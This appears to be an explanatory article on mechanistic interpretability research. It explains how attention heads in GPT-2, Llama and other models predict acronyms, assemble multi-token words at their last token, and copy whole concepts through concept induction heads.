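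The position vector that GPT-2 adds to each token's embedding seems to have little effect on which word the letter movers attend to. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the position vectors of " C" and " L" and found a negligible change in the letter movers' attention. Swapping the vectors of other pairs of capitals also made little difference.

They then tested a less obvious source, which is the attention that many heads give to the special start token at the beginning of every prompt in these experiments. A position can read only itself and earlier positions, so later tokens have more alternatives to the start token. The share of attention that goes to the start token therefore tends to fall as the text goes on.

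Suppose that a head spreads its attention evenly over everything it can read. At " C", it can read the start token, "The" and " C" itself, so the start token gets a third of its attention. At " K" it gets a fifth, and at " L" a seventh. The head adds the start token's value to the residual stream in these proportions. A later head can then tell the three capitals apart by how much of that value each one has received. (Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed this explanation in 2023 for a four-layer model that predicts argument names in computer code.)

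To test it in GPT-2, the team swapped two weights in each head's attention pattern, the one from " C" to the start token and the one from " L" to the start token. The swap lowered the logit difference for several heads and raised it for others. The team suspects that the heads where it raised the difference normally keep the model from becoming overconfident, but they left this for future work.

They then made the swap in all the heads where it had lowered the logit difference by at least 1 per cent, and looked at the effect on head 8.11. Its attention changed most when the model was predicting the first letter. When they also swapped the position vectors, the model's average prediction moved from the first letter of the acronym to the third.

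The second and third letters changed much less, as expected if the model can use the letters it has already written. Swapping neighbouring capitals had almost no effect, and García-Carrasco and colleagues think this is because the two weights are too similar. In the even-spread example, swapping " C" and " L" changes each weight by 0.19, compared with 0.13 for " C" and " K" and 0.06 for " K" and " L".

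The experiment is good causal evidence that attention to the start token helps the model find the first word. The position vectors may also matter, since the full switch from the first letter to the third came when the team swapped both the attention and the vectors.

### Whether eight heads are enough

Patching showed that the eight heads contribute to the prediction. To test whether they are sufficient, the team replaced every head's output with its average over the 800 prompts, then restored the eight heads one at a time.

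With all the heads ablated, the logit difference was negative, so on average a wrong letter had a higher logit than the correct one. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2. With all eight restored, the model performed as well as the intact one, or slightly better.

This test keeps the average outputs of the other 136 heads, which may still help with the task. Every prompt has the same layout, so these averages can preserve information common to all the prompts, including information about position. The result therefore shows that the other heads don't need to respond to the particular words in the prompt, but not that the eight heads could do the task if the others were missing.

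A later experiment makes this difference clearer. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) wrote a program that removes parts of GPT-2 Small. Starting at the last layer, it ablates one component at a time and permanently removes the component if the model's predictions hardly change. The team tested the reduced models only on the third letter.

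| Model | Accuracy on the third letter | Share of the eight heads that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Intact GPT-2 Small | about 91% | 100% |
| Reduced, with all MLPs kept | 99.9% | 20% |
| Reduced, with some MLPs removed | 78.6% | 40% |

The reduced models in the table replace each missing component with its average output, and the figures are averages over five runs. In one case, keeping two heads and all the MLPs was enough for 100 per cent accuracy.

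This result is consistent with the original circuit, because accuracy only requires the correct letter to rank first, while the earlier test measured whether the model recovered its full logit difference. Restoring head 8.11 alone had already recovered most of that difference for the third letter. The first letter may need more of the circuit, because the model has no earlier letters to use. But the result suggests that several of the eight heads contribute little. The reduced models that kept all their MLPs also did better than the intact one, so some of the heads the program removed were probably making the correct answer less likely.

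When the program replaced components with zeros instead of averages, it could shrink the model by only about 20 per cent before accuracy fell sharply. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that heads outside the circuit supply some of the positional information it uses. Setting those heads to zero removes this information, while averaging keeps it.

The third row of the table also complicates the claim that MLPs are irrelevant to the task. Its models kept more of the eight heads than those in the second row but were much less accurate. This may be because several MLPs do similar work. Patching one at a time would then have little effect, because the others could compensate, but removing several together would substantially reduce accuracy.

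### Whole words as single tokens

In the original prompts, the capital letter of each word is a separate token, which makes the letter easy to find. Many common words are single tokens, so a model usually has to infer the first letter from a longer token, such as A from " Amp".

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with prompts such as "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ", in which every word is one token. They replaced the third word and patched each head in turn. The three heads with the largest effect were 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9, all letter movers in the original circuit.

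The same heads therefore help when the letter is part of a longer token. The earlier analysis of the weights can't fully explain this, because it covered only individual capital letters. Either the OV circuits can also extract the first letter of a whole word, or earlier layers have already made that letter available in the residual stream.

The team also searched for cases where the model fails, using a program that changed the third word of each prompt until GPT-2 predicted the wrong letter. They collected 1,000 such failures, in which words beginning with A or S were far more common than in the original data. For both letters, head 10.10 contributed most to the error, and it promoted "Q".

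The study does not explain why, and it measured only what head 10.10 adds directly to the logits. Ablating the head on these prompts would show whether the model gets the letter right without it.

### Several letters in one token

The GPT-2 circuit writes an acronym one letter at a time, but a model whose tokenizer treats "DAG" as a single token has to find all three letters before it writes any of them.

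In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the made-up acronym with the single token "DAG". To trace how the model did this, they replaced its MLPs with a component that breaks the MLPs' computation into features, each of which responds to something a researcher can try to interpret.

They found three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry information from each word to the position of the prediction. There, it activates features that promote tokens with the right letter in the right place, such as those with A in the middle. These features then activate others that promote "DAG" as a whole. Another group of features represents that the text is inside an acronym that starts with N.

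Here the heads bring in all three letters in a single run, and MLP features help combine them. GPT-2 Small did not need to combine letters for the test prompts, because each prediction involved only one letter.

Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed, so their method can show what the heads carry from "Digital" but not why they attend to it. This is a large gap, and it is where the GPT-2 study is strongest. "National" had almost no direct effect on the prediction, but the researchers suspect that it helps the heads attend to the right words, which their method could not detect. The example also covers only one prompt, and the replacement component only approximates the original MLPs.

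It is unclear how far either result extends to current models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and no one has shown that much larger models have counterparts to head 8.11.

Familiar acronyms are another open question, since the test prompts used only invented phrases. After "The Central Processing Unit (CP", a model might use the letter movers, its memory of "CPU", or both. Ablating the letter movers on such prompts would be a simple way to find out. If the model still wrote "U", it would not need them for acronyms that it knows. (Getting from "CPU" back to the full phrase is a different task.)

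### A head that predicts the periods

Some heads help with an abbreviation without using the words it stands for. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* describes an "abbreviation head", head 1.3 in a two-layer model without MLPs. The head helps predict the periods in "N.A.S.A." and "D.C.".

The researchers found it by mean-ablating each head and collecting, from 100,000 samples of training text, the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. For head 1.3, these included the periods in abbreviations, but also the second halves of pairs such as "neither … nor" and the question marks that end sentences beginning with "Why".

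The ablation shows that the head affects these predictions, but the task is much easier than the one GPT-2 performs. After "N.A.S", the next token is a period whatever the S stands for, so a model can predict it from the pattern of letters and periods, even if the full name never appears in the text. If the name does appear, a model writing "N.A.S.A." could use letter movers to supply the letters and a head like this one to supply the periods.

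## How the pieces of a phrase are combined at its last token

The tokenizer of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals", neither of which means "cardinals". Before a head can retrieve that meaning, an earlier part of the model has to assemble it and store it at a position the head can read.

Models seem to combine the pieces of "cardinals" into the word's meaning at its last token, "inals", a process researchers call detokenization. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) converted the residual stream at that token into tokens, using a matrix built from the weights of concept induction heads. The resulting tokens related to sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt.

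### Why the meaning forms at the end

A position can't attend to later ones, so the vector at "card" can't include anything from "inals". The "inals" position is the first that can attend to both pieces.

The same applies to names. " Space" could begin "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so the model can't add facts about Seattle until it reaches " Needle". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give this as a possible reason why earlier studies found facts about a name concentrated at its last token.

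### Token erasure

If the last token of "Star Wars" stores the whole name, its vector might contain a record of both words. Feucht and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are classifiers that multiply a vector by a learned matrix. Each probe used a token's vector to predict that token or a nearby one. The team trained separate probes for every layer on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text.

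At most positions, the probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers, but at the last token of a name it dropped sharply in the early layers. After a few layers, the probes could no longer reliably decode " Star", or even " Wars" itself, from the vector at " Wars". The researchers call this effect token erasure.

This drop in probe accuracy appeared in Llama-2-7B on 5,063 prompts about named subjects, all of which the model answered correctly, and at the ends of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern. The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of names, so it is unlikely to have occurred just because the probes saw too few names in training. Single-token names kept nearly all the information about the token before them.

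The team also turned the effect into a score for any sequence of *n* tokens:

1. At each token in the sequence, measure how far the probes' probabilities for the two preceding tokens fall between layer 1 and layer 9.
2. Add the falls for tokens inside the sequence and subtract those for tokens outside it.
3. Add the fall in the last token's probability of itself, and divide the total by 1 + 2*n*.

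Suppose that, at "inals", the probability of "inals" falls by 0.9, the probability of "card" falls by 0.8, and the probabilities of tokens outside the word fall by a total of 0.1. The score for "cardinals" is then (0.9 + 0.8 − 0.1) / 5 = 0.32.

The score detects individual phrases poorly. On 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 44.9 per cent were multi-token words or names, but the score found less than 2 per cent of all the multi-token words. For Llama-3-8B, only 5 per cent of the sequences were multi-token words or names, though others were plausible units such as "gold medalists".

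The term "erasure" can also mislead. A linear probe can fail either because the information is gone or because the model now stores it in another form. The model can often still spell the word, so at least some of the information must survive.

### Recovering a word from one vector

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced X with the vector from the last token of a multi-token word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64 per cent of cases. The prompt contained none of the word's pieces, so the model had to get the word from the vector alone.

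For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may have no unified representation of these words, or it may have one that this prompt can't extract.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors distinguish words from nonwords. They made the nonwords by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words while keeping each piece in its usual position, so "ing" stayed at the end. A classifier that compared each vector with its four nearest neighbours reached 89 per cent accuracy on last tokens at layer 13, but only 61 per cent on second-to-last tokens, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

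The team argues that familiarity can't explain this difference, because the pieces before the end of a real word also form a familiar sequence. But the last token has access to more of the sequence, so a simple measure of familiarity could also work better there. The repetition test is stronger evidence for a stored word because the model has to produce that particular word.

The researchers split words that normally have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At layer 15, the vector at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the original word in more than 80 per cent of cases. With misspelled words, the figure was about 40 per cent.

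### How attention and MLPs combine the pieces

Attention patterns suggest that the model gathers the pieces early. In 5,571 two-token words, Kaplan and colleagues found that the second piece attended strongly to the first in layers 1 and 2. Single-token words attended less to the token before them in these layers, but more in layers 3 to 17. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traced both the preference for nearby tokens and the attention used in detokenization to the weights of GPT-2's first layer.

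Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to separate the effects of attention and the MLPs. They split words that Llama-2-7B normally represents as one token and measured how similar the late-layer vector at the last piece was to the vector for the intact word. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" gave a similarity of 0.91, but splitting "error" into "err" and "or" gave only 0.48.

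They then copied the output of one component at "or" from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the attention output of layer 1 moved the result an average of 53 per cent of the way towards the word in the successful run ("poor" in this example). Three heads accounted for most of the effect. In ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", a similar swap had about an eighth of the effect, so these heads have a much larger effect when the tokens form a word.

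For pairs that shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53 per cent. Together, the two experiments show that attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last token, where the MLP combines it with the last piece.

In longer words, the middle pieces help pass information along. The vector at the last piece carried most of the needed information by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. Busigin and Pinter found that the pieces had the same roles in all twelve models they tested, although the process took more layers in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does.

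The evidence so far does not show that the model uses the assembled meaning. Kaplan and colleagues removed the MLP outputs that could be decoded as the whole word, which affected about 5 per cent of layers. Recovery of the word from the residual stream fell from 85 to 18 per cent. The drop is partly built into the test, because they used the same method to select the outputs and to score the result.

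Their test with capital cities avoids that problem. They split country names into two pieces and asked for each country's capital. The model was right 88 per cent of the time, but only 41 per cent after they removed the outputs that represented the country's name. Removing the same number of random outputs reduced accuracy to 74 per cent. The comparison is good evidence that the model needs the assembled name to answer.

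Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have a single-token form to compare against, and the capital-city test has the same restriction. This is the main gap, because many rare names and technical terms have no single-token form, and it is not known whether the model assembles them in the same way.

### Why adding the pieces is not enough

Averaging the vectors of a phrase's tokens, the simplest way to represent the phrase, ignores their order. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. For example, if " black" is (4, 0) and " hole" is (0, 2), the average is (2, 1) in either order.

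Any method that averages fixed token vectors loses word order, but a model's attention heads can preserve it because they add a *transformed* copy of the earlier token's vector to the later token's. Suppose "black" is (4, 0), "hole" is (0, 2), and the transformation swaps the two numbers. "Black hole" then becomes (0, 4) + (0, 2) = (0, 6), while "hole black" becomes (2, 0) + (4, 0) = (6, 0).

A sum can't represent which pieces belong together. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Fact Finding*, a study of how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They found that for two-token names, heads in layers 0 and 1 bring the first name to the surname's position. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then convert the sum of the two names into a representation of the sport. These five MLPs were enough to identify the sport with 86 per cent accuracy on a filtered set of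 athletes.

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. Suppose a neuron gives each name a score and activates when the total reaches 4:

| Name | First name | Surname | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tim Duncan | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Michael Duncan | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The neuron also activates for "Michael Duncan". Changing the scores would not help, because the scores of the two real names always add up to the same total as those of the two mixed names, so if both real names reach the threshold, at least one mixed name must too. The model needs a non-linear step that responds to the first and last name together.

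The Google DeepMind team's results suggest that the meaning of a name builds up over several layers. They found evidence against a single set of neurons that each detect "Michael" together with "Jordan" and supply everything the model knows about him. Recall got worse when they disrupted the connections between the MLPs, so the layers build on one another's results. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Jordan also had little in common with those for another. The researchers say they mostly failed to work out how the lookup happens.

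Averaging also performs poorly in practice. Gong and colleagues split 500 words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and tried to match each pair to the vector for the original word. Averaging the pieces gave the right word in 23 to 67 per cent of cases across five models. Having the model process both pieces in order produced vectors that succeeded in at least 98 per cent.

Kaplan and colleagues found a similar difference when they added multi-token words to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary. On Arabic text, the original model predicted 53.5 per cent of tokens correctly. It scored 53.2 per cent when the new entries came from last-token vectors and 21.1 per cent when they came from averages. Neither test reversed the pieces, so averaging must lose information besides their order.

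### Reading out multi-token concepts

Most methods for reading a model's internal vectors produce single tokens. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the answer is "event horizon". A token-level method applied to a middle layer lists "black" among its top ten results, but it can't show whether the vector represents a black hole or something else whose name begins with "black".

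Their method, Concept Lens, works in two stages:

1. It takes likely first tokens, such as "black", and has the model complete them into candidate phrases.
2. It puts each candidate into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it, followed by "The capital of France is Paris." It derives a vector for the candidate from the model's activity during this sentence and compares it with the vector under study.

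In the example, "black hole" gets the highest score. The second stage also shows that a phrase can leave a trace beyond its last token, since the method reads it during an unrelated sentence. (The prompt encourages this by asking the model to remember the phrase.)

Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 prompts that hint at a concept without naming it. On average, the expected concept ranked in the top ten at some middle layer in 36.6 or 54.5 per cent of cases, depending on the token-level method used. The rate for an earlier method with a fixed list of concepts was 21.7 per cent. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates themselves, the rate rose to between 80 and 99 per cent, so many of the failures occurred because the search for candidates missed the right concept.

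Failing to find an expected concept is hard to interpret, because the model may reach the answer without representing that concept. A concept that does appear may play no part in the answer. To test whether the concepts affect the answer, the team replaced one concept's vector with another's while the model ran. The answer that fitted the new concept entered the top ten predictions in 28 to 61 per cent of trials, compared with less than 5 per cent for random vectors of matching size. This is causal evidence that the vectors can steer the answer, though reaching the top ten is a lenient test.

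### When the end of a phrase is uncertain

A model often can't tell whether a phrase is complete. If the tokenizer splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane", the word is still unfinished at "p", but few words begin with "windowp". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat "windowp" as a concept if it predicts "windowpane". The token erasure study similarly suggests that the model may recognise "The Eiffel Tower" from "The", "E" and "iff".

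The weaker erasure at the middle tokens of names and the 61 per cent accuracy on second-to-last tokens both fit this idea. But both results are averages over phrases with obvious endings and phrases with several possible endings, so comparing the two groups would test the idea more directly.

The model can also treat a word as complete too early. Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" in two ways. When the pieces were "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions were close to those for the intact word. When they were "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet".

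Longer phrases often contain shorter, complete ones. "Chief Executive" is already a job title without " Officer", and the vector at " Executive" can't change when " Officer" is added. A head that reads " Executive" may therefore retrieve the shorter title, while one that reads " Officer" can retrieve the full one.

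## Finding heads that carry a whole word or name

If the vector at "wing" represents the whole word "waxwing", an attention head that attends to it could retrieve the word all at once. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues searched for these "concept induction heads", where a "concept" is a multi-token word or name. They took the idea from psychologists' accounts in which people read familiar words whole and sound out unfamiliar ones piece by piece.

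The team tested four open models of similar size. Pythia-6.9b was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, Llama-2-7b on 2 trillion, OLMo-2-7b on 4 trillion and Llama-3-8b on more than 15 trillion.

### Looking at the token after next

When a model is about to repeat "waxwing", a head that copies only the next token and a head that retrieves the whole word both raise the probability of the first token, "w", so they can't be distinguished by their effect on that token.

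The effect on "ax" might distinguish a head that carries the whole word, and so has information about all three tokens, from one that has copied only "w" and has no information about "ax". Feucht and colleagues make the same argument with "cardinals". To write the word, the model has to turn its representation back into "card" and "inals", so a head that carries this representation should help with both tokens.

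### Patching one head in the "waxwing" prompt

The test prompt has two halves, separated by a line break. The first half contains random tokens followed by a multi-token name. The second half repeats the random tokens and the name's first token, and the model has to predict the name's second token. The random tokens come from shuffled passages of real text, so the prompt is less likely to contain tokens that were rare in the model's training data.

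In an altered version of the prompt, different random tokens replace everything in the first half. With "waxwing" as the word and invented random tokens, a shortened pair of prompts looks like this:

| Prompt | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Original | lamp, seven, bar, w, ax, wing | lamp, seven, bar, w |
| Altered | old, near, cup, run, tip, blue | lamp, seven, bar, w |

In the original prompt, "waxwing" followed "bar" the first time, so the model has good reason to expect "ax" after the final "w". The altered prompt gives it no such reason. The researchers then test each head by activation patching:

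1. They run the original prompt and save the head's output at the second "bar".
2. They run the altered prompt and record the probability of "ax" after the final "w".
3. They run the altered prompt again, but replace the head's output at "bar" with the saved one, and record the probability of "ax" again.
4. They subtract the first probability from the second.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "ax" has a probability of 0.020 in step 2 and 0.050 in step 3. The head has then raised the probability by 0.030, although "ax" does not appear in the altered prompt.

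Patching at "bar" matters because an ordinary token induction head would retrieve "w" there, whereas it could retrieve "ax" at the final "w" of the original prompt. The altered prompt already has "w" as its next token, so patching in a copy of "w" should do little to make "ax" more likely.

The patched output also can't affect "ax" directly, because the model predicts "ax" one position later. A head in a later layer has to move the new information from "bar" to the final "w". The test therefore measures the combined effect of the patched head and whatever carries its output forward.

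### The concept copying and token copying scores

To score a head, Feucht and colleagues repeat the test with many names and average the results. In slightly simplified notation, the concept copying score of head *h* in layer *l* is:

Concept copying(*l*, *h*) = (1/|*C*|) Σ [*P*(*c*₂ | altered prompt with the head patched) − *P*(*c*₂ | altered prompt)]

*C* is the set of names, |*C*| is the number of names, and the sum runs over every name *c* in the set. *P* is the probability the model gives to a token, and *c*₂ is the second token of *c*.

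The team used 1,024 names from CounterFact, a dataset of statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass", so the score measures how a head handles names, and "waxwing" only illustrates the method. The team expected similar results for ordinary multi-token words, because their study of token erasure had suggested that models treat names and such words alike.

They also needed a score for heads that copy one token at a time. For this, they replaced the names with random sequences of tokens and measured the first token instead of the second:

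Token copying(*l*, *h*) = (1/|*R*|) Σ [*P*(*r*₁ | altered prompt with the head patched) − *P*(*r*₁ | altered prompt)]

*R* is the set of random sequences, and *r*₁ is the first token of each sequence *r*. The model predicts *r*₁ at "bar", the patched position, so the head can affect this prediction directly.

The next table compares two imaginary heads, again with invented numbers.

| Token to predict | Probability without a patch | With head A patched | With head B patched |
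|---|---|---|---|
| "ax", after "w" | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.021 |
| First random token, after "bar" | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.041 |

If every prompt gave the same results, head A would have a concept copying score of 0.030 and a token copying score of 0.001. Head B would score 0.001 for concept copying and 0.040 for token copying. Feucht and colleagues rank all heads in a model by each score and study the top of each list, so a small score is enough if most other heads score lower.

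The actual concept copying scores are much smaller than those in the table. In Llama-2-7b, head 14.1 has the highest score, 0.0011, about ten times that of the next head. Patching it raises the probability of a name's second token by about a tenth of a percentage point on average. A small effect makes sense because the patch restores only one of the model's 1,024 heads, and the others still work from the altered prompt. The average doesn't show how much the effect varies between names. A head would score about 0.0011 if it raised the probability by that amount for every name, or if it raised it by 0.55 for two names and had no effect on the other 1,022.

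### Where the heads attend

If concept induction heads retrieve a whole word, they should attend to its last token, where the model seems to store the word's meaning. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, Llama-2-7b copies the phrase "the false azure in the windowpane". When the model reaches the second "the", its highest-ranked token copying heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while its highest-ranked concept copying heads attend to "ane", the last token of "windowpane".

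To measure this across all heads, the team used the same kind of prompt but ended it at the last random token, which is "bar" in the example above. They calculated two averages:

Last-token matching(*l*, *h*) = (1/|*C*|) Σ *A*(*x*, *c*ₘ)

Next-token matching(*l*, *h*) = (1/|*R*|) Σ *A*(*x*, *r*₁)

Here *x* is the last random token in the second half, *c*ₘ is the last of a name's *m* tokens, and *A* is the head's attention from the first position to the second. For "waxwing", last-token matching measures the attention from "bar" to "wing". The team drew equal numbers of two-, three-, four- and five-token names for this score. Next-token matching is essentially the prefix-matching score used to find token induction heads.

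Both scores adjust the attention weights for how much each position can contribute. Heads often give a large weight to the start token, whose value vector may be so short that it adds almost nothing to the output. The researchers therefore multiply each weight by the length (L² norm) of the value vector at that position, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. An invented example shows the effect:

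| Position | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product | Adjusted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| "wing" | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "ax" | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The raw weights suggest that this head mostly attends to the start token, but "wing" contributes more to the head's output. The adjustment still ignores the direction of the value vectors, so it can't show which tokens the head promotes.

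In Llama-2-7b, the top 16 token copying heads tended to have high next-token matching scores, and the top 16 concept copying heads tended to have high last-token matching scores. Across the model's heads, token copying had a correlation of 0.63 with next-token matching, which accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in token copying scores. Concept copying had a correlation of 0.44 with last-token matching, which accounts for only about 19 per cent of the variation in concept copying scores.

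Both correlations were statistically significant in all four models, but with so many heads, even a weak correlation can be significant. Among 1,024 heads, a correlation of 0.11 would be significant at the 0.001 level that the team reports for Llama-2-7b. The researchers also describe the plots as quite noisy. Attention to the end of a name is therefore only a rough clue that a head copies names.

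Last-token matching scores are also lower overall than next-token matching scores, which the researchers attribute to attention on earlier pieces of words that the model can already guess.

It is less clear how these heads find the end of the word. A token induction head can get from "bar" to "w" because the model marks "w" with the token before it. The same kind of mark would not lead a concept induction head to "wing", because the token before "wing" is "ax". Some part of the model has to record at "wing" that the whole word came after "bar", or give the head another way to find "wing". The attention scores show where the head attends, but not what information its query and key match on.

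### Whether the heads copy the whole word

A head that makes "ax" more likely may have copied the whole word "waxwing", but it could also have copied "ax" alone, or "w" and "ax" as unrelated tokens, without any information about the word's meaning.

To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the *second* token of the random sequences. If the heads only copied short lists of tokens, they should do so equally well when the tokens form no word. Some heads raised the second token's probability, but in every model the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that the heads copy meaningful units.

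The comparison would be stronger if it used logits instead of probabilities. Suppose a head adds one point to a token's logit and leaves the others unchanged. A token with a probability of 0.05 rises to 0.125, while one with a probability of 0.001 rises to only 0.0027. The first increase is about 44 times the second, although the head added the same amount to both logits. The second token of a name is usually easier to predict from the first than one random token is from another, so this effect could account for some of the threefold difference.

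The attention scores do not have this problem. A head that copied only "ax" should attend to "ax", while the concept copying heads tend to attend to the end of the name. In a two-token name, the second token is also the last, so attention to it fits either explanation. Three quarters of the names in the attention test were longer, so their second and last tokens were different. But the scores average over all lengths, so results for the longer names alone would be better evidence.

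Neither test rules out that a head sends a more general signal, such as one indicating that a name comes next. After "w", this signal could make "ax" more likely because "waxwing" is a word the model has learned. It would not help with random tokens, so it would produce the same difference between names and random sequences. This possibility deserves attention because, in both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also has by far the highest function vector score. The output of a function vector head indicates which task the model should perform.

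A simple control would be to save the head's output from a prompt with a different name, such as "Space Needle" instead of "waxwing", and patch it into the same altered prompt. If "ax" became just as likely, the head would be sending a general signal. Translation experiments provide some evidence against this, since patching many of these heads together can change which word the model writes.

The largest gap is that the team scored only the first and second tokens, for both names and random sequences, so there is no direct evidence that a head that raises the probability of "ax" also raises that of "wing". A test could end the prompts with "w" and "ax", keep the patch at "bar", and measure the change in the probability of "wing". A head that had copied only the first two tokens should then have little effect. The test would also need a control for how easily the model can guess "wing" after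 "w" and "ax".

The concept copying score also doesn't require a head to make the first token more likely. The researchers calculated each head's effect on the first token of each name, but didn't use it to identify concept induction heads because a token induction head could have the same effect. A head that carries a whole name should normally help with both tokens, so it would be useful to know how many of the top concept copying heads do.

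### Layers and overlap

Feucht and colleagues found that the top 16 concept copying heads in each model were concentrated in the early to middle layers. The top token copying heads were more scattered and more often in late layers.

This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the early layers first combine the pieces of a word and concept induction heads then retrieve the result. But the scoring method also favours this pattern. A concept copying head affects the second token only if a later layer carries its output to the next position, so a head in the last layer would score zero even if it carried the whole word. The token copying score does not have this limit. Comparing where the heads attend, without using the causal scores, would help show how much of the difference comes from the scoring method.

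Few heads ranked near the top for both scores. The two scores were negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. A head that is good at copying random tokens is therefore no more likely than others to be good at copying names.

The highest-ranked token and concept induction heads overlapped more in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b than in the two Llama models. To explain a different result, Feucht and colleagues suggest that token and concept induction may be partly fused in Pythia-6.9b because it had so little training. Limited training can't fully explain the overlap, since OLMo-2-7b had twice as much training as Llama-2-7b.

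Some heads fit neither group neatly. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score, but it also attends to "ane" in the "windowpane" example. Head 13.23 is a concept copying head, but its next-token matching score is about 0.20, so it also attends a fair amount to the next token. The researchers suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a concept.

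### How concept induction heads develop during training

If some heads can do both jobs, a concept induction head might begin as a token induction head and later learn to attend to the ends of words. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b have public training checkpoints, so Feucht and colleagues could calculate the same scores at different stages of training and plot them for the top four heads of each type.

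In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept induction heads had high token copying scores before they became concept induction heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. Even in OLMo-2-7b, this order doesn't show that the heads had to learn token copying first. Token copying is useful early in training, so a head might learn it first and later learn something else for unrelated reasons.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this more directly by making token copying less useful during training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model without computing the loss on tokens that completed a pair already present in the context, so the model got no training signal for predicting those tokens. When "waxwing" appears for the second time, for example, "ax" and "wing" don't count towards the loss, because the pairs "w", "ax" and "ax", "wing" have already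 appeared. The rule excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens.

The change greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 training steps, the model completed repeated random sequences correctly 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A third model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5 per cent, so the loss of training signal alone can't explain the drop. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the model with reduced copying.

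Concept induction heads still formed. Şahin and colleagues ranked the heads in each model by concept copying score, and the ranked scores followed a similar trend across models. This is good evidence that concept induction heads can develop without many strong token induction heads. However, the model could still copy to some extent, and the main results come from one training run per method.

The comparison doesn't rule out that these heads usually develop from token induction heads, because it shows how many heads have high scores but doesn't follow each head through training. In the ordinary model, many heads reached a high prefix-matching score early and then declined, as they would if they later took on other roles. Şahin and colleagues also cite correlational evidence from Yin and Steinhardt that some heads with high prefix-matching scores change in this way. The same kind of head may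 therefore develop in more than one way.

Heads that promote "ax" formed even though the model got no training signal for predicting "ax" in a repeated "waxwing". This may be because the first token, "w", usually still counted towards the loss, since the token before it was often different the second time the word appeared. A head that retrieved the whole word would help predict "w" and could make "ax" more likely as a side effect.

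## Exact copying and copying by meaning

If concept induction heads carry the meaning of a word and token induction heads copy its tokens, disabling each group should impair the model on different tasks. A model without its concept induction heads should have trouble translating "chiens" as "dogs" but still be able to repeat a meaningless string. A model without its token induction heads should have trouble repeating the string but still be able to translate the word.

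In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues tested this by ablating the heads that scored highest in their patching experiments. Ablating the two groups had largely separate effects in three of the four models. They then moved head outputs between prompts in different languages, which gives better evidence of what information the heads carry.

### Disabling each group of heads

Each test prompt contains a numbered list of ten words and then a second list, in which the model has to fill in the last item. In the translation task, the first list might be in French, and the second gives English translations of the first nine words.

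| Task | Example pair | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | "chiens", "dogs" | The meaning |
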